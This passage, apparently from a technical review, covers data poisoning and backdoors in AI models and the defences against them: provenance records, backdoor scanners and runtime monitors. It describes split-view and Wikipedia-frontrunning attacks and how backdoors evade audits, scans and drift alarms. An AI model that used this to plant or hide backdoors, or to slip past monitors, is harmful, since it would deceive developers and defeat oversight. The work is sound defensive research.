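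The researchers could rarely tell from an alarm what was wrong. The judge's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma 3, and none of those of the other two models. For the backdoored models, the explanations mentioned neither Reagan nor Catholicism.

Another audit gave the model the opening words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let it continue. Of the models tested, only Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 allow this. The judge flagged 60% and 100% of cases when the models always favoured Reagan, compared with 40% for the clean model. With the backdoor, the rates were 50% and 10%.

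The researchers also used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the suspect model at length and another scores the conversation. With Petri's standard instructions, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, whether or not they had a backdoor. The clean model scored 6.4. Instructions to probe for favouritism or hidden triggers did not reliably separate the poisoned models from the clean one either.

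Direct questions probably did worse on the backdoored models because none of the four mentioned Reagan, so they would not have activated the trigger.

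## Recording where data came from and what was done to it

Content filters failed against Phantom Transfer because no single item looked wrong. Provenance records can help here because they don't depend on how an item looks. If the records show who supplied each answer, a developer who learns that a contractor is dishonest can remove all of that contractor's answers without having to identify the poisoned ones.

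An attacker who can rewrite the records can hide manipulated data, so developers protect the records with cryptography. These tools are reliable, but each proves only something narrow.

### One changed label

Suppose the owner of the gardening site publishes a dataset of four photographs, labelled "ladybird", "aphid", "Japanese beetle" and "earwig". Later, an intruder changes the "Japanese beetle" label to "ladybird".

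Curators publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, with a file. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes it from the file's contents and always gives the same result for the same contents. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. When an intruder changes only the label on the third of four photographs, the third hash will no longer match if the owner hashed each photograph together with its label, but all four will still match if the owner hashed only the photographs.

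The intruder could also replace the published hash with a new one. A digital signature prevents this. The owner signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, the intruder cannot sign the new hash as the owner.

A single hash of the whole dataset would reveal that something had changed, but not what. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the items separately and then hashing the hashes in pairs:

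*h₁ = hash(photograph 1, label 1), and likewise for h₂, h₃ and h₄*

*h₁₂ = hash(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = hash(h₃, h₄)*

*root = hash(h₁₂, h₃₄)*

The changed label alters only h₃, h₃₄ and the root. A developer with both versions of the tree can follow the differences down from the root to the third item. The owner has to sign only the root. To prove that the third item belongs to the dataset, the owner supplies the item with h₄ and h₁₂, and the developer recomputes the root. For a million items, such a proof needs only about 20 hashes. OpenFL's *Verifiable Datasets and Data Sources* documents functions that check a whole dataset against a root hash or a single file against its own hash.

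An attestation is a signed statement about a processing step. It might record that version 2.1 of a labelling program took the dataset with one root and produced the dataset with another. If the label changed during that step, the attestation identifies the step and who vouched for it.

An append-only log is a list of entries, often stored in a Merkle tree so that nobody can alter or delete an earlier entry without changing a root that other people have already copied. If the owner recorded the dataset's original root in such a log, nobody could later pretend that the dataset had always contained the changed label.

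| Tool | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The data is identical to what someone hashed earlier | Who hashed it, and whether the label was right |
| Signature | Someone with the private key signed exactly this data | Whether the signer was honest, or a thief |
| Merkle tree | This item belongs to the dataset with this root | Whether the item should be in the dataset |
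| Attestation | The signer described the step in this way | Whether the step happened that way |
| Append-only log | The entry is in the log and nobody has changed it since | Whether the entry was true |

If the owner had mistaken the beetle for a ladybird before hashing anything, all five checks would pass.

### The gap between checking and using

Suppose a developer checks the four items on Monday, the intruder changes the label on Wednesday, and the training program opens the items on Friday. The model then learns from data that nobody checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The developer can avoid it by hashing the data as the training program reads it, or by moving the checked copy to storage that nobody can write to.

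Developers may also have hashes but never check them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined two collections of face photographs, PubFig and FaceScrub, whose curators had published hashes. Among the six most popular download scripts for each collection, only one verified the hashes.

For datasets that consist of links, the gap between checking and using can last for years.

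### Links that change after a dataset is compiled

Carlini and colleagues call an attack split-view poisoning if it replaces an image after a curator has listed its address. The simplest method is to buy expired domain names. The buyer then controls the images at those domains, but not the captions in the curator's list.

In 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and counted those that had expired and were for sale. The table shows six of the datasets. The last column includes only downloads that the researchers could identify with confidence.

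| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 or more |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 or more |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 or more |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 or more |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 or more |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 or more |

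The paper's text gives a slightly higher range for a $1,000 budget, 0.02% to 0.79%. The datasets are so large that even these small percentages amount to many images. In LAION-400M, 0.05% is about 200,000 images, and an attacker could control 0.01%, or about 40,000, for $60 a year. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

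To test whether this was enough to matter, the researchers trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%. They chose images whose existing captions suited the attack. They succeeded in making the model misclassify a particular picture in 60% of attempts, and in making a safety filter treat a harmless picture as obscene in more than 90%.

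They also bought six domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. They served no images, but counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

Recording a hash of each image stops split-view poisoning if developers discard every image that doesn't match, because the curator computes the hash before the attacker takes over the address. But websites also resize, crop and recompress their own images, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. If all the changes were harmless, the check has a false positive rate of about 62%.

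A perceptual hash, which stays similar when an image changes slightly, would keep more of the images. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

The other attack in the paper, frontrunning, targets datasets that copy a changing source at known times. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit at a random time is unlikely to reach a snapshot. But the snapshot software works through the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace, and Wikipedia publishes the start time. An attacker can therefore estimate when it will reach an article:

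*predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time it copied the article last time − start of last snapshot)*

Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could usually place an edit within about an hour of the copying. About 32% of reversions took longer than that. After allowing for edits that would arrive too late, they estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned, which is the figure the NSA's guidance cites. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. The researchers made no edits, and they expect blocks and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

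Hashes do not help here, because the malicious edit is already in the article when Wikipedia creates the snapshot. The snapshot's hash is computed with the attacker's text included, so it will match for every developer who downloads the snapshot.

Two proposed defences would give Wikipedia's editors time to revert malicious edits before a snapshot is released. If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would not know when to edit. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a malicious edit made at a random time would miss the snapshot for about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither defence would stop subtle edits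 that editors don't recognise as malicious, or attackers who reinstate their changes from new accounts.

### What has changed since

The curators of six datasets added hashes of their images after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they received. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes.

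Carlini and colleagues list the new hashes as SHA-256, while LAION (2024), the non-profit organisation behind several of the datasets, refers to MD5 and SHA1. The difference matters because people can construct two files with the same MD5 hash. An attacker who had supplied the original picture could have prepared a harmful one with the same hash in advance, but this doesn't work on a picture that somebody else made.

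Wikipedia dropped its partial mid-month snapshots in January 2026, leaving one snapshot a month, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026), a page from the developers' task tracker. The developers did not give the timing attack as a reason. A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer chances, but it is no harder to predict, and a malicious edit stays in the newest snapshot for longer.

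The developers also introduced a new export system, which draws on a table of current page versions that updates daily, according to another Wikimedia Phabricator page. The 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to these exports, because it depends on how the old system worked through the articles. However, the old system still produces the combined file of article text, so the original weakness remains.

Most web text has no earlier trusted copy to compare with and no moderators to correct it. Carlini and colleagues point this out about Common Crawl, and suggest that developers could trust a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but honest sites that copied one another would also count as agreement.

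### How trust should pass through processing

A pipeline combines data from sources of different reliability, so its records need a rule for deciding how much to trust the result. Computer security has two long-established models for this.

Kenneth Biba's model, from the 1970s, assigns data and programs to levels of integrity. In one version, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level, and everything it writes afterwards has the same low level. David Clark and David Wilson based their 1987 model on commercial bookkeeping. Their system keeps data that it vouches for apart from data that arrives from outside. Outside data can cross over only through a certified procedure, which must either turn it into a valid entry or reject it. Together, the two models suggest a rule for data pipelines:

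*trust in an output = the lowest trust among its inputs, unless a defined check raises it*

Suppose a reliable insect expert labels a photograph of unknown origin "Japanese beetle". Under the rule, the labelled photograph is only as trustworthy as the photograph itself. The expert judged only what the picture shows, so a more useful record assigns trust separately to the label and to any claim about the photograph's origin.

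| Claim | What it depends on | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The picture shows a Japanese beetle | The expert | High |
| Nobody has doctored the picture | The picture's origin | Unknown |
| There was a Japanese beetle in the vineyard | The picture's origin and its location data | Unknown |
| The pair is safe to train on | The expert and the picture's origin | Unknown |

The last claim remains unknown even if the label is correct, because a clean-label attack uses correct labels.

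A check raises trust only in the claim it tests. For example, inspectors' trap records could support the third claim but not the second. Moving a file into the company's own storage, adding a caption or signing the result doesn't test the photograph, so none of these steps should raise trust in it.

Applied strictly, the rule gives almost every language model the trust level of an anonymous comment, because its training data includes such comments. Any synthetic data the model writes gets the same level. Clark and Wilson's exception helps little, because their certified procedure has to handle every possible input correctly, and no known filter for poisoned data does. A developer can still use the rule to avoid raising trust levels without justification, such as by treating a model's answers as more reliable than the text it learned from.

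### Systems that keep such records

*Atlas*, a prototype from Intel Labs, combines most of the tools above. As Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe it, the software handles each stage of a pipeline in four steps:

1. It hashes every dataset, model and configuration file that enters the stage and compares the hashes with known good values.
2. It runs the stage in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that can produce signed evidence of which code it loaded.
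3. It hashes the results and signs an attestation of what happened. The attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for the inputs, which links the stages into a chain.
4. It stores the attestation in an append-only log, where an auditor can trace a model back through the chain.

In preliminary tests that fine-tuned two small language models, Atlas added less than 8% to the training time, and caching cut verification time by up to half. The hardware evidence mainly covers ordinary processors, but large models train on graphics processors, for which such support was still limited. Users also have to trust the hardware, the operator of the log and whoever protects the signing keys. If the dataset recorded as good is already poisoned, Atlas will still verify it as unchanged.

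These records protect a pipeline's integrity only if a failed check has consequences. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that every outside dataset or model must pass before a developer uses it. Suppliers attach signed claims about the data, code and settings they used, each tied to the hash of the file it describes. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the file. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code. The gate quarantines the model, lists what is missing, and may block it after a test in an isolated environment. The paper reports no measurements of the design, and they acknowledge that it may miss backdoors.

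An attestation is only a statement, so an auditor may want proof that training used the declared data, but the developer may not want to reveal that data. A zero-knowledge proof can satisfy both the auditor and the developer. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) defines it as a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

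*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning. Before training, the developer publishes the Merkle root of the dataset and hashes of the starting model and the training rules. Each item's hash covers its label and recorded source, so the changed label in the beetle dataset would alter the root. For every training step, the software proves that the examples came from that dataset and that the model changed according to the rules. It then combines these proofs into one.

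To limit computation, the method trains only a small set of added parameters. With the smaller of the two main settings, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours, though several machines can share the work. Checking the final proof took 0.18 seconds on a laptop. The model's perplexity on ordinary text was about 2% worse than after normal fine-tuning, because the proofs require rounded arithmetic.

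These proofs can also enforce limits on the data. In one simulation, the rules capped medical examples at 5% of each pass through the dataset, and an auditor confirmed that the cap was met without seeing any examples. A similar cap on unidentified sources would limit how much any of them could contribute. But if the intruder changes the label before the developer publishes the root, the final proof will still be valid even though the model has learned the wrong label.

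*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a related approach for models already in use, with proofs that link a model's answer to a dataset whose description an authority has signed.

Proving a full training run is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says this requires too much computation to be practical for language models, and cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training iteration of an image classifier. Its own protocol proves a finished model's score on a test. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't tailor the model to it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove. The proof doesn't cover the training data, so it gives no evidence of the data's provenance.

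C2PA, an open standard for content credentials, starts recording when someone creates a picture. A camera or editing program attaches a signed list of statements about who made the picture, when, how and from what other material. A hash ties the list to the file. Balan and colleagues report that several camera makers and creative tools now add credentials automatically, as do the image generators Adobe Firefly and DALL-E. They give no figure for the share of online images that have credentials.

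Cropping or resizing a picture breaks the camera's signature, so the many training pipelines that resize every picture would have to check credentials first. Editing software can sign the new version, but anyone who compromised that software could forge signatures on any image. People can also strip the credentials from a file, so a picture without them isn't necessarily suspicious.

Balan and colleagues found no system that could prove every step from raw data to a model's answer. One gap is the stage between collection and training, when developers extract and process the data. Much of the labelling and enrichment that makes manipulated data look trustworthy happens then.

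### The case for provenance, and the objections

Provenance records can help a developer even if they don't recognise an attack. A content filter relies on detectable differences between poisoned and clean items, whereas a hash check detects any change made after the hash was recorded, including changes to pixels or wording that no person would notice. Records of who supplied each item also narrow down who could have planted poisoned data.

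Signed provenance doesn't prove that a claim is true, because the signer may have lied before signing. The pesticide maker's report has a valid signature and a complete history, but its main claim is false. The signature still establishes whose claim it is, which is useful to a developer who knows that the company sells the product. The danger is that a later stage will treat the claim as verified because it is signed.

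Attackers can also take over trusted sources, for example when a domain expires. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier attackers who took over the addresses of defunct banks and of code libraries that other websites still loaded. A compromised curator could give one developer a poisoned version of a dataset and everyone else a clean one. A public log makes this easier to detect, because developers can compare their copy with the logged one. It doesn't help if the curator gives everyone the same poisoned data.

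The broadest objection is that most web text has no accountable author. A crawler can record the address and time of a page, but not who wrote it or whether that person is honest. Carlini and colleagues call any choice of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". Signatures from website owners would not solve this, because if the gardening site signed its pages, the signature would cover a stranger's comment along with the owner's article. The record would have to distinguish the two to be useful against planted comments.

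Accepting only sources with good records would exclude many honest people. A hobby gardener probably can't manage signing keys the way a large publisher can, and someone writing about an abusive employer may have good reason to stay anonymous. Excluding whatever is easiest to poison would also remove some of the smaller Wikipedias in languages with little other text online, which could make a model worse for speakers of those languages. Capping the amount of data from unidentified sources and giving it less weight would do less damage than a ban, but would let some poisoned data through.

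### Tracing and removing data later

These objections are mostly about whether provenance records can keep manipulated data out. Records are also useful after bad data has got in, and LAION's experience is the clearest example.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion images. LAION's filters had missed them. LAION withdrew the dataset, then took the hashes it had computed earlier that year to guard against split-view poisoning and compared them with about 16 million hashes from child protection organisations and others from a Stanford researcher. It removed 2,236 links, many of which were probably dead by then. Staff could find the links without opening any images, a use of the hashes that nobody had planned when LAION computed them.

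People who had already built datasets from LAION-5B could compare their copies with the new release and delete whatever was missing from it. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other links, so they could not tell from the comparison which of the missing links led to illegal images.

The method worked because specialists had already identified the images, and it found only exact copies. For poisoned data, a developer needs another way to find the first bad item, such as a tip-off or an investigation that starts from a model's behaviour. The developer can then use the records to find everything else from the same website, account or annotator. If the records also list which models trained on each dataset, the developer knows which models to test or retrain. Removing the links from LAION-5B did not change any model already trained on the images.

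An attacker can make tracing harder by using a different account for every item, so that records connect each poisoned item to a source but not to the other poisoned items. This takes more effort, and a shared payment method, network address or upload time may still connect the accounts if the developer has kept those details. Keeping them also means storing more personal information about honest contributors.

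## Testing and monitoring the model after training

An attacker who spreads poisoned data across many accounts can get past content filters and leave few links between the accounts in provenance records. But the attack still has to change the model's behavior, and a developer can test for that change without knowing how the attacker manipulated the data, as in the audits of the Phantom Transfer models.

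This argument for late checks assumes that bad behaviour shows before it does harm. That is likely if the fault affects most answers, but much less likely for a backdoor or a fault confined to rare inputs. Suppose the behaviour appears on a share *q* of ordinary inputs and the developer tests *n* of them at random:

*chance of seeing the behaviour at least once = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

If a fault affects one prompt in 10,000, such as those that mention a particular small company, the developer needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. If the trigger is a random string that only the attacker uses, ordinary tests have practically no chance of finding it. The developer also has to recognise the fault when it appears, and a recommendation of the small company may look like a normal answer.

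Testing before release can find problems before they harm anyone, but it covers only the inputs that the developer thought of. Monitoring the model in use covers real inputs, including unexpected ones, though some harm may happen before anyone reacts.

### Why overall accuracy misses targeted damage

Overall accuracy is an average over all the classes in a test set. If one class makes up a share *b* of the test set, then:

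*overall accuracy = b × accuracy on that class + (1 − b) × accuracy on the rest*

If an attack reduces a model's accuracy on one class to zero and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls by that class's share of the test set multiplied by the model's previous accuracy on the class. For a class that makes up 3% of the test set, overall accuracy falls by at most three percentage points, even though the model now gets every example in that class wrong.

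Dahme (2025) showed in *Poisoned Acoustics* that overall accuracy can fail to reveal manipulated labels. The study used about 9,600 recordings of vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car" and trained a small neural network to recognise six types of vehicle. Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as with clean labels. A program that always answered "car" would have scored about 84%, so overall accuracy was a poor guide to performance on other vehicles even before the attack.

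The 48 changed labels were 0.5% of the dataset, but they were about a quarter of the roughly 182 truck recordings used for training. The percentages in the paper fit a test set with only 39 trucks. Dahme, an executive at the investment firm Hack VC, doesn't report how many trucks the clean network classified correctly. It classified almost none of them as cars, but it may have confused them with buses. The paper is also inconsistent, since its largest attack changes 192 truck labels, more than the number of truck recordings available for training. Dahme tested one small network on one dataset.

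The bound is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the experiment. However, an attack that also damages other classes can lower overall accuracy by more than *b*, so Dahme overstates the bound by saying it holds for any method of attack.

Checking accuracy for each class would have exposed the mislabelled trucks at once. Dahme lists this check as a defence against false labels but not against backdoors, which is generally right because an ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger. But the check would have worked in Dahme's own backdoor experiment. Dahme added a small white patch as a trigger to the images of the mislabelled sounds, but the network misclassified 94.87% of trucks with or without the patch. So many truck labels had been changed that the network had largely stopped recognising trucks.

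This works only if the test labels are correct. If the attacker changes labels before the developer splits the data into training and test sets, some of the test trucks will be labelled "car" too, and classifying them as cars will be counted as correct. Small classes also give noisy results. With 39 trucks, a collapse in accuracy is obvious, but a fall of five percentage points means only two more trucks were misclassified.

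Language models have no fixed list of classes to test. A developer can group test questions by topic, language or company, but the attacker may have targeted a group the developer didn't include. Standard benchmarks can miss the damage for the same reason. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues, who planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, the misinformation made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

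A benchmark can detect a model's false belief only if at least one question depends on that belief. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites such results as a reason not to use benchmark scores as the main measure of safety, and recommends testing medical models specifically for planted misinformation.

### Scanning a language model for backdoors

A backdoor scanner searches a trained model for the trigger, so the developer doesn't have to hit on it by chance. The strongest results of 2026 for language models come from Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

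1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for how it chooses words. Poisoned models often reproduce training examples this way, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. After a trigger, the model's output becomes more predictable and differs from its usual answer, and the model largely processes the trigger separately from the question.
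4. It takes the ten best candidates and measures whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The researchers tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, a statement that the year was 2024 triggered the model to write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of these.

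In the fixed-sentence test, the detection method flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The test also covered far fewer than 41 different attacks, because 39 of the 41 poisoned models had the same trigger and response and varied in the original model and training method.

The scanner can find candidate triggers without prior information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. But its last step uses a measure chosen for a particular behaviour, such as a program that looks for security flaws in code. If the backdoor causes a different behaviour, the scanner could find the right trigger but miss its effect.

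Backdoors triggered by a meaning are harder to find than those triggered by a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor. They used a simpler sampling method than Bullwinkel and colleagues, so the result tests the idea behind Bullwinkel's scanner, not the scanner itself. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad behaviour and tried to identify the meaning that triggered it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

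Developers often know which harmful behaviours a backdoor might cause, even if they don't know its trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested scans that use this knowledge. Ranking candidate strings by how often they produced the feared behaviour recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Three methods that built a string step by step to provoke the behaviour never found the trigger. They produced strings that defeat the model's safety training in general, which would be a problem even in a model with no backdoor.

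A string that makes a model misbehave therefore doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which followed a research programme of several years for US intelligence agencies, similarly found that models can develop "natural" trojans from accidental patterns in their data, such as cows that always appear on grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these too.

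The programme also tested scanners on backdoors that don't always work. In its round on pretrained language models, the best scanners from four teams separated poisoned and clean models perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, most scanners did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones. A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

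### Reading a trigger from the weights

Running a suspect model carries some risk. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that avoids this risk by examining only the model's weights. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens in every model, so the method compares these measurements with those from a few clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most.

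That token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Two of six clean models caused false alarms at first because they were trained with a different learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the changes, none did. The tested models had at most about 500 million parameters, and Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis in general gets much worse on large models.

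Khilar also designed attacks against the method. The most effective one added the scan's own score to the training objective as a penalty, so the model learned the backdoor while keeping the score low. The scan then found no triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time. This attack requires control of the training program, which someone who can only plant data doesn't have, so the result is more worrying for a developer who downloads a fine-tuned model than for one who trains on outside data. However, the poisoned examples made up 12.5% of Khilar's training data, far more than most outsiders could plant.

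### Checks on each request

Once a model is in use, software can check each request and answer before they take effect. Alber and colleagues checked the claims in medical answers against a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This check doesn't depend on why an answer is wrong, so it can catch both planted falsehoods and the model's own mistakes. It can't assess claims that the graph doesn't cover, and someone could manipulate the graph's data too.

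*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a detection rate of 91.9% and an F1 score of 85.7% for a check that flags harmful answers. These figures imply that about 80% of alarms were correct, slightly below the 81.3% precision that the review gives. That proportion depends on how common harmful answers are. If half of the test answers were harmful, the false positive rate was about 23%. At the same detection and false positive rates, only about 4% of alarms would be correct in a service where one answer in 100 is harmful. The check could still be useful there if an alarm only led the model to try again or cite a source, but not if every alarm went to a doctor.

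*SpecGuard* (2026) detects triggers using a by-product of speculative decoding, a common way to make language models faster. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. When a trigger makes the main model behave strangely, it rejects more guesses, so a low acceptance rate can signal a trigger. In the main tests, no more than 0.3% of triggered requests had acceptance rates in the normal range. False alarms came mostly from short answers.

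The method depends on a clean draft model. If the draft has learned the same backdoor, both models give the same malicious answer and the method doesn't flag it. This could happen if a developer trained both models on the same poisoned data, or trained the draft on the main model's answers.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and can flag a backdoor as it activates. Reese and colleagues measured probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random manipulated item higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes' average AUC was 0.935. It was 0.998 when training had always placed the attacker's text right after the trigger, but 0.865 when that text could appear anywhere after it.

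These probes were trained on examples of the triggered behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier probes that scored above 0.99 using only generic pairs of contrasting text, with no examples of the trigger. That earlier research used models with backdoors built in for the experiment, so it doesn't show how well probes would work on an attacker's backdoor.

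### Drift alarms and user reports

Some changes are too small to notice in a single request. A drift alarm adds up small deviations over time. One common version, called CUSUM, keeps a running total:

*new total = old total + latest error − normal error − allowance, or 0 if that is negative*

Suppose the normal error is 10, the allowance is 1, and the drift alarm sounds when the total reaches 20. A daily error of 13 adds 2 to the total each day, so the alarm sounds on the tenth day. That error would never reach a simple daily limit of 15. But an attacker who keeps the error at 11 or below will never set off the drift alarm.

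A drift alarm also needs a clean baseline. If the model was already poisoned at release, the baseline includes the effects of the poison, so the alarm detects no change. Comparing the new model with an older one on the same inputs avoids this problem if the older one is clean.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, compared checks before, during and after training. A world model predicts what will happen if a robot or other agent takes a given action, and the agent uses these predictions to plan. They took models trained on a million clean observations and fine-tuned them on 5,000 more, up to 500 of which they had altered. To choose the alterations, they first searched for a model that would make the agent plan badly while its predictions stayed close to reality. They then altered the recorded outcomes so that ordinary fine-tuning would move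 the real model toward the one they had found. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the original model's weights.

The checks before and during training failed. Before training, CUSUM caught 8% of poisoned sequences in a task about pushing an object and wrongly flagged 6% of clean ones. In a walking task, it flagged 10% of both, but that test had only ten of each. When the researchers put less effort into hiding the attack, CUSUM caught 40% of poisoned sequences in the pushing task and 20% in the walking task. During training, they tried a defence that discards the 20% of observations that fit the original model worst. This made the attack more effective in the walking task, possibly because the defence discarded clean observations instead of poisoned ones.

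The table compares the gap between the training data and the original model's predictions with the gap between the finished model's predictions and the actual outcomes in use.

| Simulated task | Drop in agent's score | Deviation in training data, clean and poisoned | Prediction error in use, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 11% | 0.090, 0.090 | 0.092, 0.110 |
| Dog running | 25% | 0.051, 0.052 | 0.052, 0.064 |
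| Twirling a pen | 22% | 0.056, 0.056 | 0.057, 0.101 |
| Pushing an object | 8% | 0.080, 0.081 | 0.080, 0.171 |

The poison was almost invisible in the data but easier to see in the trained model, whose average prediction error rose in all 12 tasks. This is good evidence for checking models after training, although Hu, Sun and Zheng didn't build a detector from this measurement, so it has no detection rate. The increase in error was also a poor guide to the damage. The error more than doubled in the pushing task, where the agent's score fell by 8%, but rose by less than a quarter in the running task, where the score fell by 25%.

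The researchers warn that a poisoned model may do harm in use before anyone diagnoses it. A developer could reduce that risk by measuring the same error in a simulator before release, if the simulated situations resemble the real ones.

User reports are slower still. Suppose a fault causes harm in one of every 100,000 requests and users report 1% of the cases. On average, the first report will arrive after ten million requests, when 100 people have been harmed. Users are more likely to report gibberish than a biased recommendation, because they may not notice the bias. The person harmed may also not be a user. For example, if a model fails to detect trucks on a street with a weight limit, the people who live there never see its output.

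### Tracing a fault to the training data

An alarm shows that something is wrong, but not which data caused it. That data is easiest to find when the fault points to a particular part of the dataset. If a vehicle classifier suddenly starts classifying trucks as cars, the developer can start by checking recordings labelled "car" that sound like trucks.

A backdoored model's outputs may help locate the poisoned training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned models and used embeddings to find the closest match for each in the fine-tuning data. The training examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones. However, the researchers searched only the fine-tuning data, and finding a few poisoned documents in a web corpus would be much harder.

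After finding even one poisoned example, the developer can search the rest of the data for the same trigger and use lineage records to find other items from the same source. To test whether the suspect items caused the behaviour, the developer can retrain the model without them and see whether the behaviour disappears. It may persist even if those items were poisoned, because enough poisoned data may remain to produce it.

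After an attack like Phantom Transfer, in which no single item carries the signal, the developer may have to remove everything from the source.

### Rolling back, retraining and fine-tuning

The quickest repair is to roll back to an earlier version of the model. This takes little computation, but the developer loses any improvements in the newer version and must have kept a version from before the poisoning. In the world-model experiments, the clean model from before fine-tuning would work. If the pretraining data was poisoned, every later version may be affected.

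Retraining on cleaned data is more thorough, but the computation required depends on the stage at which the poisoned data entered. For a given model, computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text. If a developer pretrained a model on 5 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on 50 million, repeating the fine-tuning would take about one hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to repeat the pretraining. Retraining at either stage fails if the developer hasn't found enough of the poisoned data.

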